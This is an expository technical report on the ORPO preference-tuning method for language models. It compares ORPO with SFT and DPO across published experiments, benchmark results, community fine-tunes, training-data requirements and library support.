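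In the safety experiment, training on one kind of harm made answers about another kind somewhat less safe. The odds term probably did not cause this, because SFT alone on a mixture of both kinds lowered the violence and physical harm score to 38.7%. Part of the drop may come from the model learning to answer at all, since a base model's rambling reply can pass a safety filter without being a refusal.

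### Diversity of answers

Hong and colleagues tested whether ORPO makes a model's answers more alike. They sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts at temperature 1.0, which draws tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities. They used Gemini Pro to turn each answer into a vector representing its content and computed the cosine similarity between vectors, where a higher value means less diversity.

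| Model | Similarity within a prompt | Similarity across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2 7B, SFT then DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

These must be plain averages over pairs of answers, because the formula printed in the paper can't give a value above 0.25.

Models trained with ORPO gave more similar answers to the same prompt than models trained with DPO, and less similar answers to different prompts. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to each instruction. Less variety per prompt would make a model more consistent, but less useful for brainstorming or for methods that sample many answers and keep the best one.

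The evidence for a general difference between the methods is weak. The within-prompt difference for Llama-2 is only 0.012, and Hong and colleagues give no margin of error. They say elsewhere that the outputs of their Llama-2 model trained with SFT and DPO "could not be evaluated". A malfunctioning model might write erratic answers to the same prompt and similar filler for different prompts, and so produce the same pattern. The ORPO runs also had up to ten epochs of supervised training, compared with one for the DPO models, and repeated supervised training tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Without results for SFT alone, the measurements aren't enough to separate these explanations.

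The source of the training data may affect diversity more than the choice of loss. Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on pairs in which a larger teacher model wrote the preferred response. This greatly improved transfer and raised ORPO's win rate on news summaries to 82.4%. But they found that training on such data causes mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same answer each time. ORPO users who rely on a teacher model for their preference pairs run the same risk.

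## What the original experiments showed

Hong and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, they trained small models on the same data with four methods. In the second, they trained three larger base models with ORPO and compared them mainly with chat models from other developers. The first set allows a fairer comparison between methods, but all the scores in the abstract come from the second.

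### Small models trained on the same data

The small models belong to Meta's OPT family and have 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained each size on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, using SFT, DPO, ORPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

| Method | Starts from | Length of training | Peak learning rate |
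|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Base model | 1 epoch on the chosen responses | 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | SFT model | Up to 3 epochs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PPO | SFT model | 4 passes over each batch of generated responses | 10⁻⁵ |
| ORPO | Base model | Up to 10 epochs | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The final DPO and ORPO models were the checkpoints with the lowest evaluation loss, so the ORPO models may come from well before the tenth epoch.

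A separate reward model judged the answers for each dataset. It was OPT-1.3B, trained for one epoch to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The models answered the test prompts at temperature 1.0, and the answer with the higher reward won. The table shows how often ORPO won, averaged over three rounds of sampling. The last column is an estimate derived from the other figures.

| Dataset | Model size | ORPO over SFT | ORPO over PPO | ORPO over DPO | DPO over SFT (estimate) |
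|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0% | 66.1% | 41.7% | 88% |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7% | 79.4% | 49.4% | 83% |
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0% | 65.9% | 70.9% | 59% |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2% | 71.4% | 48.8% | 74% |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5% | 85.8% | 50.5% | 80% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4% | 65.7% | 57.8% | 62% |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO in every comparison. DPO beat ORPO at 125M parameters, the two were about even at 350M, and ORPO won at 1.3B. Hong and colleagues emphasize this trend and say that their 2.7B results continue it.

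However, ORPO did not improve relative to SFT as the models grew, and its win rate over SFT was lowest at 1.3B on both datasets. The estimates in the last column suggest that DPO got worse relative to SFT instead. I calculated them assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of DPO beating SFT equal the odds of ORPO beating SFT divided by the odds of ORPO beating DPO. For the 1.3B model on HH-RLHF, the odds are 3.55/2.44, or 1.46, which is a win rate of 59%. At 125M, the same calculation gives 88%.

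So most of the trend probably reflects a DPO baseline that worked less well at 1.3B. The reason is unclear, but Hong and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for DPO at every size, and those settings may have suited the largest model poorly. The standard deviations they report, at most about one point, come from repeated sampling of the same trained models, so we can't tell from them whether the trend would recur if the models were retrained.

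On UltraFeedback with the 350M model, ORPO beat PPO more often than it beat SFT, which suggests that PPO had made the SFT model worse. Hong and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability and to a mismatch between reward models, since they trained PPO against a 350M reward model but scored the results with the 1.3B one.

The wins over SFT are large, but the ORPO models could train on the chosen responses for up to ten epochs and the SFT models for only one. An SFT run of the same length would have shown how much the odds term contributed. All the win rates also depend on a small judge model trained on preferences from the same dataset.

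### Phi-2, Llama-2 and Mistral

Hong and colleagues trained the larger models, Phi-2 (2.7B), Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback alone. They took the scores of the released chat models from public leaderboards. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates without length control. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* also warns that the benchmark's prompts are mostly simple instructions.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
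|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | SFT | 48.37% | 0.11% | – |
| Phi-2 | SFT, then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% | – |
| Phi-2 | ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% | – |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | RLHF | 71.34% | 4.96% | 6.27 |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | RLHF | 81.09% | 7.70% | 6.65 |
| Llama-2 7B | ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% | – |
| Tulu 2 13B | SFT, then DPO | 89.5% | 10.12% | 7.00 |
| Zephyr α | SFT, then DPO | 85.76% | 8.35% | – |
| Zephyr β | SFT, then DPO | 90.60% | 10.99% | 7.34 |
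| Mistral-ORPO-α | ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% | 7.23 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | ORPO | 91.41% | 12.20% | 7.32 |

Llama-2 trained with ORPO clearly beat the chat version of the same model, by 9.9 points on AlpacaEval 1 and 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. Its lead over the 13B chat model, 0.2 and 1.7 points, is much less certain because each model's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points on the first benchmark and 0.8 on the second. Llama-2 Chat learned from human feedback, while the ORPO model learned from labels by GPT-4, which also judges AlpacaEval, so part of ORPO's advantage may come from a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

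### The lead over Zephyr β

The best-known figure is Mistral-ORPO-β's score of 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2, against 10.99% for Zephyr β. Both models start from Mistral 7B. The gap is 1.21 points, and each score has a standard error of nearly 1 point. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. Zephyr β scored 0.02 higher on MT-Bench, also far too small a difference to matter.

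KAIST AI, the authors' group, trained the two ORPO models with the same configuration but on different versions of the UltraFeedback pairs. It trained *Mistral-ORPO-⍺ (7B)* on the pairs that Tunstall and colleagues had prepared for Zephyr, and *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)* on a version cleaned by Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools. The Greek letters are version names, and this β is unrelated to the β in a preference loss.

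Mistral-ORPO-α is the better model to compare with Zephyr β, because both learned from the same preference pairs. It scored 0.34 points higher than Zephyr β on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.68 points lower on AlpacaEval 1. Mistral-ORPO-β, trained on the cleaned data, scored 0.87 points higher than Mistral-ORPO-α on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.49 points higher on AlpacaEval 1. So more than two-thirds of Mistral-ORPO-β's lead over Zephyr β on AlpacaEval 2, and all of its lead on AlpacaEval 1, came with the cleaner data.

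Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Zephyr had SFT on UltraChat and then three epochs of DPO, while the two Mistral-ORPO models had a single epoch of ORPO. Hong and colleagues did not train their own Mistral model with SFT and DPO.

Length could also have affected the ranking, since raw win rates favor long answers. In one example from the ORPO paper, GPT-4 and Mistral-ORPO were asked for a brief description of the book *Matilda*. GPT-4 wrote four paragraphs and Mistral-ORPO wrote one, and the judge preferred GPT-4's answer. To assess verbosity, Hong and colleagues had ChatGPT generate ten instructions that ask for shorter or longer answers, but report no results from them.

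KAIST AI later reported a length-controlled win rate of 14.7% for Mistral-ORPO-β, higher than the raw 12.20%, so long responses probably didn't inflate the model's score. A July 2024 copy of the leaderboard in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* lists the same 14.7% for Llama-2 Chat 70B and 17.1% for Mistral 7B v0.2, a later chat model from Mistral.

### The failed two-stage baselines

Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2 and Llama-2 with one epoch of SFT followed by up to three epochs of DPO. The results were poor. After DPO, Phi-2 scored 0.78% on AlpacaEval 2, equivalent to about 6 wins in 805 comparisons. DPO improved its AlpacaEval 1 score by only 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.8 on each score. Llama-2's outputs could not be evaluated after either stage.

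They take the Llama-2 failure as support for ORPO, which they say can learn the task and the preference quickly from limited data. A problem with the baseline is a more likely explanation. At the λ of 0.2 they used for Llama-2, most of ORPO's loss is ordinary SFT on the same chosen responses, and the peak learning rates were similar. If one epoch of SFT left Llama-2 unable to write a usable answer, adding a small odds term probably wouldn't have fixed that. The difference could have come from more epochs of training or from a fault in the SFT run, for instance in the chat format.

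Ai2 had no such trouble when it applied Zephyr's DPO recipe to Llama-2 models of all sizes. *Camels in a changing climate*, its paper on the work, reports that the recipe "worked straightaway", with significant gains on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. One of those models is the Tulu 2 13B in the table above, which scored 10.12% on AlpacaEval 2. This shows that Llama-2 can learn well from SFT followed by DPO, but it doesn't prove that the ORPO paper's baseline had a bug, because Ai2 did SFT on its own instruction data instead of on UltraFeedback.

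The evidence for Phi-2 is similar but weaker. The model *phi-2-dpo* went through SFT and then two epochs of DPO on only 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with the same β of 0.1 and a peak learning rate six times as high. Its developer says it follows open-ended instructions well, but the documentation gives no AlpacaEval score to compare with the 0.78%.

The 21-point gap between ORPO and DPO for Phi-2 on AlpacaEval 1 is therefore a poor guide to how the methods compare when both work properly. The two Phi-2 models also differed in training length, as the models in the OPT experiments did.

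### What one training run achieved

The results are more convincing as evidence that ORPO can turn a base model into a usable chat model in a single run. The ablation by Tunstall and colleagues is a useful comparison because it also started from Mistral 7B and used the same preference data.

| Training of Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the base model | 30.8% | 4.76 |
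| SFT on UltraChat | 85.7% | 6.64 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 78.5% | 6.19 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then 1 epoch of DPO | 86.1% | 7.00 |
| ORPO on the base model, 1 epoch (Mistral-ORPO-α) | 87.9% | 7.23 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then 3 epochs of DPO (Zephyr β) | 90.6% | 7.34 |

DPO alone failed on the base model, while ORPO worked without a separate SFT stage. ORPO scored between Zephyr's recipe with one epoch of DPO and the same recipe with three.

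The comparison also gives some indirect evidence that the odds term helped, even at λ = 0.1. The model given a second round of SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers scored 9.4 points lower on AlpacaEval 1 than Mistral-ORPO-α. However, the two models had different starting models and training settings. A direct test would train the base model on the chosen responses alone, with ORPO's settings and λ = 0.

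ORPO also did well on IFEval, a test of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The scores therefore don't depend on a judge's taste. The strict score below is the share of prompts whose answers met every instruction. The loose score counts each instruction separately and forgives some formatting differences.

| Model | Whole prompt, strict | Each instruction, loose |
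|---|---|---|
| Zephyr β (7B) | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 44.4% | 63.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 52.1% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-ORPO-α (7B) | 50.1% | 61.6% |
| Mistral-ORPO-β (7B) | 52.9% | 66.2% |

Mistral-ORPO-β beat Zephyr β by more than 10 points on the strict score, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. This is much stronger evidence than the AlpacaEval result, and Mistral-ORPO-α also had a clear lead. The main weakness is that KAIST AI measured only its own models and took the scores for the other three from a post on Twitter. A different prompt format or software version could account for part of the gap.

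On MT-Bench, the two Mistral-ORPO models scored about as well as Zephyr β, although they were trained only on single-turn conversations and half of the test consists of follow-up questions. In *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, Hong also reports a run judged by Gemini Pro instead of GPT-4, in which Mistral-ORPO scored 7.60 and Zephyr β scored 7.40. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on using GPT-4 as the judge.

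Mistral-ORPO-β scored about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo in categories that call for descriptive writing, but it was weak at coding and mathematics. Hong and colleagues suspect that the 61,000 UltraFeedback examples used for training included too few that covered those skills.

Those 61,000 pairs are also the basis for the claim that ORPO needs less data. Hong puts Zephyr's total at 270,000 conversations, most of them from UltraChat. ORPO skipped the UltraChat stage, and four A100 GPUs were enough to train the 7B models. But preference pairs take more work to produce than single answers. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues needed about 256,000 scored responses. The saving is therefore much smaller for a developer who has to create the pairs than for one who downloads the finished dataset.

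All these AlpacaEval 2 scores are low by later standards. In the leaderboard's last update, in December 2024, a fine-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a length-controlled win rate of 76.7%, according to Klu. The top entry, at 86.5%, was an adversarial "null model" submitted to show how easy the test is to game.

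## Use in openly released models

Within about six weeks of the March 2024 preprint, developers had used ORPO to fine-tune a 141-billion-parameter model on 32 data-center GPUs and an 8-billion-parameter model on a single rented GPU. This quick adoption is good evidence that the method is easy to use but weak evidence of its quality, because the releases also differ in base model and data, and either may account for a good score.

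### The largest release

Hugging Face, Argilla and KAIST trained Zephyr-ORPO-141B to test ORPO at scale. They started from Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts base model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 141B-A35B*, training for three epochs on 7,000 preference pairs took 1.3 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is about 42 GPU-hours and 660 updates. The "A35B" in the model's name stands for 35 billion active parameters, a figure the developers later corrected to 39 billion in *zephyr orpo 141b A35b v0.1*.

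At this size, not needing a reference model makes a practical difference. If the team trained all the weights in the common setup, at about 16 bytes per parameter, the model needed about 2,256 GB of the 2,560 GB available on 32 GPUs with 80 GB each. A 16-bit reference model would have added 282 GB, leaving almost no room for intermediate results. To use DPO on the same machines, the team would probably have had to compute and store the reference log-probabilities before training.

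The developers compared the result with two other open chat models. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and AGIEval consists of questions from exams written for people.

| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | BBH | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-ORPO-141B | 8.17 | 65.06 | 58.96 | 44.16 |
| DBRX Instruct | 8.26 | 52.13 | 48.50 | 41.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 8.30 | 55.08 | 45.31 | 47.68 |

Zephyr's lead of 10 to 13 points on IFEval is too large to be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The MT-Bench scores are too close to separate the models. But the three models started from different base models, and Mixtral 8x7B has about a third as many parameters as Zephyr. The comparison shows that 7,000 pairs were enough to turn a strong base model into a competitive assistant. The team would have needed an SFT run on the same 7,000 chosen responses to measure how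 much the odds term contributed.

In *The model generated some unexpected results in the answer*, the user songkq reported that an answer in a public demo contained a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by a question in Chinese. This suggests that the model had not fully learned the chat format. Tunstall and colleagues saw similar behavior in their Mistral model trained with DPO and no SFT. However, this is only one report, and a demo that formats conversations wrongly can cause the same fault.

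### A recipe for one GPU

Maxime Labonne published a complete recipe in April 2024 in *Fine-tune Llama 3 with ORPO*, a community article on Hugging Face. It turns the base version of Llama 3 8B into a chat model as follows:

1. Load the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each and attach LoRA adapters to the attention and feed-forward layers. This combination is known as QLoRA.
2. Add a chat template, including new tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends.
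3. Draw 1,000 pairs at random from orpo-dpo-mix-40k, a collection that Labonne assembled from existing preference datasets, and hold out 1% of them for evaluation.
4. Train for one epoch with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶.
5. Merge the adapters into the original weights.

Training took about two hours and 20 GB of memory on one L4, a modest data-center GPU available to rent through Google Colab. At the same speed, one epoch on all 40,000 pairs would take about 80 hours.

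This appealed to hobbyists and small teams because they needed only one dataset and one training run, and could use a ready-made trainer instead of writing the loss themselves. They didn't have to choose a separate SFT dataset or decide when to stop the first stage. In *OrpoLlama-3-8B*, mayacinka repeated the recipe with 1,500 pairs on the same kind of GPU, also in two hours, and presented the result as a demonstration of its speed. Featherless' *Llama 3 8B Orpo v0.1* (2024) describes another version, which the developer dfurman trained on 4,000 pairs from Labonne's collection.

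Memory was probably a smaller advantage here than for Zephyr, since DPO with adapters needs no second copy of the model either.

Labonne's 1,000-pair model barely learned the preference. By the end of the run, it gave the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one in only slightly more than half of the pairs. One epoch on so few pairs is very little training. The learning rate was also low, since adapters usually need a higher rate than full training, for which Hong and colleagues used 8 × 10⁻⁶. Labonne advises "increasing" the rate to about 10⁻⁶ for a serious run, which must be a slip, because that is eight times lower than 8 × 10⁻⁶.

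Labonne then tested the model on four groups of multiple-choice questions. The table also includes scores from the model's Hugging Face page for a later version trained on the full dataset.

| Model | Average | AGIEval | GPT4All | TruthfulQA | Bigbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 45.42 | 31.10 | 69.95 | 43.91 | 36.70 |
| ORPO, 1,000 pairs | 46.76 | 31.56 | 70.19 | 48.11 | 37.17 |
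| ORPO, full dataset | 48.63 | 34.17 | 70.59 | 52.39 | 37.36 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 51.34 | 41.22 | 69.86 | 51.65 | 42.64 |

The model trained on 1,000 pairs improved on every test, but more than three-quarters of its average gain came from TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Its other gains were all below half a point. Labonne points out that the later version beat Meta's chat model on GPT4All and TruthfulQA. The margins were about 0.7 points, and on GPT4All the base model was already ahead before ORPO training. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how well a model writes answers, which is what preference training is supposed to improve.

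### Reading the training logs

Small runs like these are easy to misjudge from their logs. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's implementation, states that a rising reward margin means the model is generating better responses. The margin is the difference between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, multiplied by λ. At λ = 0.1, TRL logs a tenth of the actual difference, so a margin that looks close to zero may reflect a larger difference. The logged accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher likelihood, so λ doesn't affect it.

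A positive margin can also hide a failure. *ft-Llama3-8b-orpo*, another model trained on Labonne's dataset, has these evaluation results:

| Logged quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0.0749 |
| Mean log odds ratio | 0.7314 |
| Preference loss | 0.7026 |
| Accuracy | 0.40 |

The margin and the mean log odds ratio are both positive, but the model ranked 60% of the pairs wrongly, and its preference loss was slightly higher than 0.693, the loss for a tie. This can happen when a few pairs with large differences dominate the average. For example, two pairs with a log odds ratio of 2.95 and three with −0.75 would give almost exactly the same mean, loss and accuracy.

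The evaluation set also has to be large enough to measure accuracy reliably. Labonne's split leaves ten pairs for evaluation, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

### Starting from a model that already follows instructions

Many developers apply ORPO to a model that has already had instruction tuning. A prominent example is Shenzhi Wang's Llama3-8B-Chinese-Chat, which started from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and was trained on about 100,000 preference pairs, according to PromptLayer's *Llama3-8B-Chinese-Chat*. SourcePulse's *Llama3-Chinese-Chat by Shenzhi-Wang* explains that the aim was to stop Llama 3 from answering Chinese questions in English or mixing the two languages.

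The developers trained all the parameters of the later Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat for three epochs with λ = 0.05, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 128 pairs per update, according to the settings they list on Hugging Face. At this λ, the loss in the worked example puts about 27 times as much weight on raising the probability of the chosen response as on lowering that of the rejected one. Ordinary SFT on the chosen responses might well have had most of the same effect.

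Swift's *Best Practices for ORPO Algorithm*, a guide for another training library, ms-swift, uses a much stronger preference term for a similar purpose. Its example trains adapters on Llama 3 8B Instruct for two epochs, with λ set to 0.5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. In each pair, the chosen response is in Chinese and the rejected one is in English. Such pairs suit ORPO's averaged likelihood because the two responses differ in nearly every token. But since the English answers need not be bad, the pairs teach the model which language to use and little about what makes an answer good.

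The official examples apply ORPO to models that have already been instruction-tuned. TRL's quick-start script trains Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, although the documentation calls it the base model, and the example in EasyDeL's *Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) Trainer* starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Following either example adds a training stage to a model that has already been through at least one. That can be a sensible way to adapt a model, but its success doesn't support the claim that one stage can replace two.

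PromptLayer's *Llama3-70B-Chinese-Chat* reports that the ORPO-trained 70-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4 on Chinese benchmarks. Much of that ability could have come from Llama 3 70B Instruct, the model it started from. Measuring what ORPO added would require comparing the two models on the same tests.

TRL's default learning rate, 10⁻⁶, is better suited to this use than to training a base model. Gorbatovski and colleagues got the best results for base models at 10⁻⁵. A developer who trains a base model at the default rate may therefore see little progress and wrongly blame ORPO.

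### What the training data must contain

In most preference datasets, the chosen response is only guaranteed to be better than the rejected one. ORPO requires the chosen response to be good in its own right, because its supervised term trains the model to reproduce that response regardless of the rejected one.

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. One response shows its working but gets 398, and the other changes the subject. A judge may reasonably prefer the first. DPO would also train the model toward the wrong answer, but this effect weakens once the gap between the responses is wide enough. ORPO's supervised term keeps raising the probability of 398 until it is close to 1.

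The chosen response in an UltraFeedback pair may still be poor, since it is only the best of four responses to a prompt. The dataset also has labeling errors. While preparing data for a DPO model called Notus, Argilla sorted the chosen responses by overall score and found that many high scores did not match the quality of the text, so it made a curated version of the dataset. Such errors do more harm in ORPO than in DPO, because ORPO trains the model to imitate the chosen response even when it is bad.

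Developers should therefore filter pairs by the absolute quality of the chosen response as well as by the gap between it and the rejected one. If the chosen response is poor, they can replace it with a better one or drop the pair. How good it needs to be depends on the starting model. The answers in UltraFeedback date from 2023, and many are worse than what a good chat model from 2026 would write. Training such a model to imitate them could make it worse, even if every preference label is correct.

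Labonne's orpo-dpo-mix-40k is convenient, but it combines datasets built for DPO. Its name reflects that ORPO and DPO accept the same data format, but a shared format doesn't guarantee that the chosen responses are good enough to imitate.

When ORPO starts from a base model, the preference pairs must also cover everything the finished assistant should do, because there is no separate SFT dataset. The 7,000 pairs for Zephyr-ORPO-141B came from Argilla's version of Capybara, a synthetic dataset of multi-turn conversations, so the model could learn to handle follow-up questions. The developers warn that they did not align the model for safety and that it can produce problematic answers.

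Length limits can damage good training data by cutting off responses. By default, TRL allows 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together. In the version documented in early 2025, the trainer shortened the prompt first, then the responses if necessary. A shortened response can lose its ending, including the end-of-turn token, so the model trains on fewer examples of when to stop. The developers of Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat raised the limit to 8,192 tokens.

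### Software support

Developers can train with ORPO in most popular open-source libraries for fine-tuning, many of which depend on TRL.

| Library | Support for ORPO |
|---|---|
| TRL | Its own trainer, now experimental |
| Axolotl | Supported; the library builds on TRL |
| Unsloth | Works with TRL's trainer |
| LLaMA-Factory | Supported through TRL |
| ms-swift | An option in its preference-training command |
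| EasyDeL | Its own trainer |

In April 2024, Labonne listed TRL, Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory as supporting ORPO. Diehl's *Fine-tuning with ORPO and Unsloth* shows how to combine Unsloth with TRL's trainer. According to the library comparison in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), OpenRLHF and torchtune do not support ORPO and offer DPO as their only preference method.

Hugging Face did a lot to make ORPO easy to adopt. Its Alignment Handbook, a collection of training recipes, includes scripts for ORPO, continued pretraining, SFT and DPO, according to the description on Ecosyste.ms. Kashif Rasul, Lewis Tunstall and Alvaro Bartolome contributed the ORPO trainer to TRL. They also built Zephyr-ORPO-141B, the largest release, with Hong and Lee. Because the method's inventors and the trainer's developers worked on that model, it was not an independent test of ORPO.

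TRL's maintainers have since given ORPO a less prominent place. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists the move of the ORPO trainer to an experimental module in version 0.26.0, which came out on December 9, 2025. Scripts written for older versions, including Labonne's, need a new import:

```
# Older versions
from trl import ORPOConfig, ORPOTrainer

# Current versions
from trl.experimental.orpo import ORPOConfig, ORPOTrainer
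```

von Werra (2026), in *trl 1.0.0*, warns that anything in the experimental module may change or disappear in any release without notice. A team that relies on ORPO should therefore record the exact version of TRL that it uses. This also applies to teams that use TRL through another library, since changes in TRL can break software built on it.

The release that moved ORPO's trainer to experimental status also moved the trainers for PPO, CPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual responses labeled good or bad. The maintainers say they decide which trainers become stable by weighing actual use against the work of maintaining them, so the move was not a judgment on the quality of ORPO's models. SFT and DPO are both stable. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation listed both KTO and ORPO as experimental in June 2026, but in the updated list from August, KTO was stable and ORPO was not. This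 suggests that ORPO has too few users to justify the work of maintaining it as a stable trainer, or at least that the maintainers gave it a lower priority than KTO.

Documentation outside TRL is also uneven. AWS Neuron's ORPO tutorial for Amazon's AI chips describes beta as controlling the model's divergence from a reference model, which ORPO does not use. Beta defaults to 0.01. If it is λ, as in TRL, the preference term would make up only about 1% of the loss in the worked example, and training would be almost indistinguishable from SFT.

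## One stage against two: ORPO compared with SFT followed by DPO

ORPO's fourth premise is that one stage can replace two. This means both that adding the odds term to SFT produces a better model than SFT alone, and that minimizing the two losses together works as well as minimizing them one after the other. For chat models, the evidence supports the first claim but goes against the second.

Hong and colleagues could not settle either point with their baselines, because they trained their SFT models for only one epoch, compared with up to ten for ORPO, and started their DPO runs from those SFT models.

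### Five ways to train on the same data

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using the chosen responses for SFT and the full pairs for the preference losses, so no method benefited from extra data such as UltraChat. They tuned each method and reported its best result.

| Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
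|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then the odds term alone | 24.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

The standard errors of the length-controlled win rates are between 0.4 and 0.9 points, so most of the gaps are far too large to be noise.

One-stage ORPO scored more than twice as high as SFT. Both were trained on the same chosen responses, so the odds term probably accounts for most of the gain. More SFT might have closed part of the gap, because the SFT model trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, while ORPO did best after two epochs at 10⁻⁵. But when Tunstall and colleagues gave their Mistral model a second round of SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers, its scores fell. ORPO also did best here with a heavily weighted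 odds term (λ = 1.0).

SFT followed by training on the odds term alone scored 9.3 points higher than one-stage ORPO, and neither stage used a reference model. Unequal tuning can't explain the gap, since the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for one-stage ORPO and only three learning rates for the odds term after SFT.

Continuing to imitate the chosen responses while learning the preference lowered the score. The run with SFT followed by the full ORPO loss, which kept the supervised term during preference training, scored only 13.4%, while the run that started from the same kind of SFT model without keeping the term scored 24.1%. The 13.4% run also did no better than one-stage ORPO, so the SFT stage didn't help by itself. ASFT followed the same pattern, scoring 14.5% in one stage, 11.4% after SFT with the supervised term and 16.4% after SFT without it. Karouzos and colleagues also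 found that an SFT stage before ORPO didn't help, and even made their summarization models worse on news articles.

One weakness of this comparison is the limited range of learning rates. The run that kept the supervised term did best at 10⁻⁶, the highest rate tested after SFT, so a higher rate might have raised its score. The increase probably would not have closed the gap of almost 11 points, because one-stage ORPO used a rate ten times as high and reached only 14.8%.

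ORPO without its supervised term performed about as well as DPO. Its lead of 0.7 points in LC win rate is well within the margin of error. DPO led by 2.2 points on both the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, though the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. Correcting for length raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score by 6.3 points and DPO's by 3.4, which suggests that DPO's answers were longer. That could also have helped DPO on Arena-Hard. One-stage ORPO scored less than half as high as DPO on Arena-Hard, so it was clearly not an adequate substitute for two-stage training on this model and dataset.

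### Why continued imitation may hold a model back

The supervised loss is lowest when the model's answers match the distribution of the chosen responses. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses explain their reasoning but only 30% of the rejected ones do. SFT trains the model to explain its reasoning 60% of the time. The odds term favors explanations because they are more common among the chosen responses, and it can push the model well above 60%. If the supervised term stays in the loss, it pulls the model back toward 60%.

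This would matter for UltraFeedback, where the chosen response is often the best of four mediocre answers. SFT on those responses produced a model with an LC win rate of only 6.7%, so imitating them is not enough. A preference term can move the model further in the direction that separates better answers from worse ones. This explanation is an inference from the scores, and Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test it.

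An older comparison fits it fairly well. In 2024, Meng and colleagues tested ORPO and DPO in four settings as baselines for SimPO. In the two base settings, they ran SFT on UltraChat, then preference training on UltraFeedback. In the two instruct settings, they started from released chat models, sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst.

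| Starting model | LC before preference training | LC, ORPO | LC, DPO | Arena-Hard, ORPO | Arena-Hard, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 8.4% | 14.7% | 15.1% | 7.0% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 6.2% | 12.2% | 18.2% | 10.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 25.8% | 32.6% |

DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in all four settings, although the difference on the first Mistral model was only 0.4 points. ORPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with Mistral Instruct. Response length may explain part of that lead, because the two methods had the same raw AlpacaEval win rate in this setting and ORPO fell behind only after the length correction.

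All of these runs started ORPO from a model that had already been through SFT, so they do not directly test one-stage training. Meng and colleagues note that ORPO did better starting from the SFT models than from base models. This seems to conflict with the comparison on UltraFeedback alone, where a prior SFT run did not help the full ORPO loss. The results probably differ because Meng and colleagues' SFT stage added about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues reused responses that ORPO would train on anyway.

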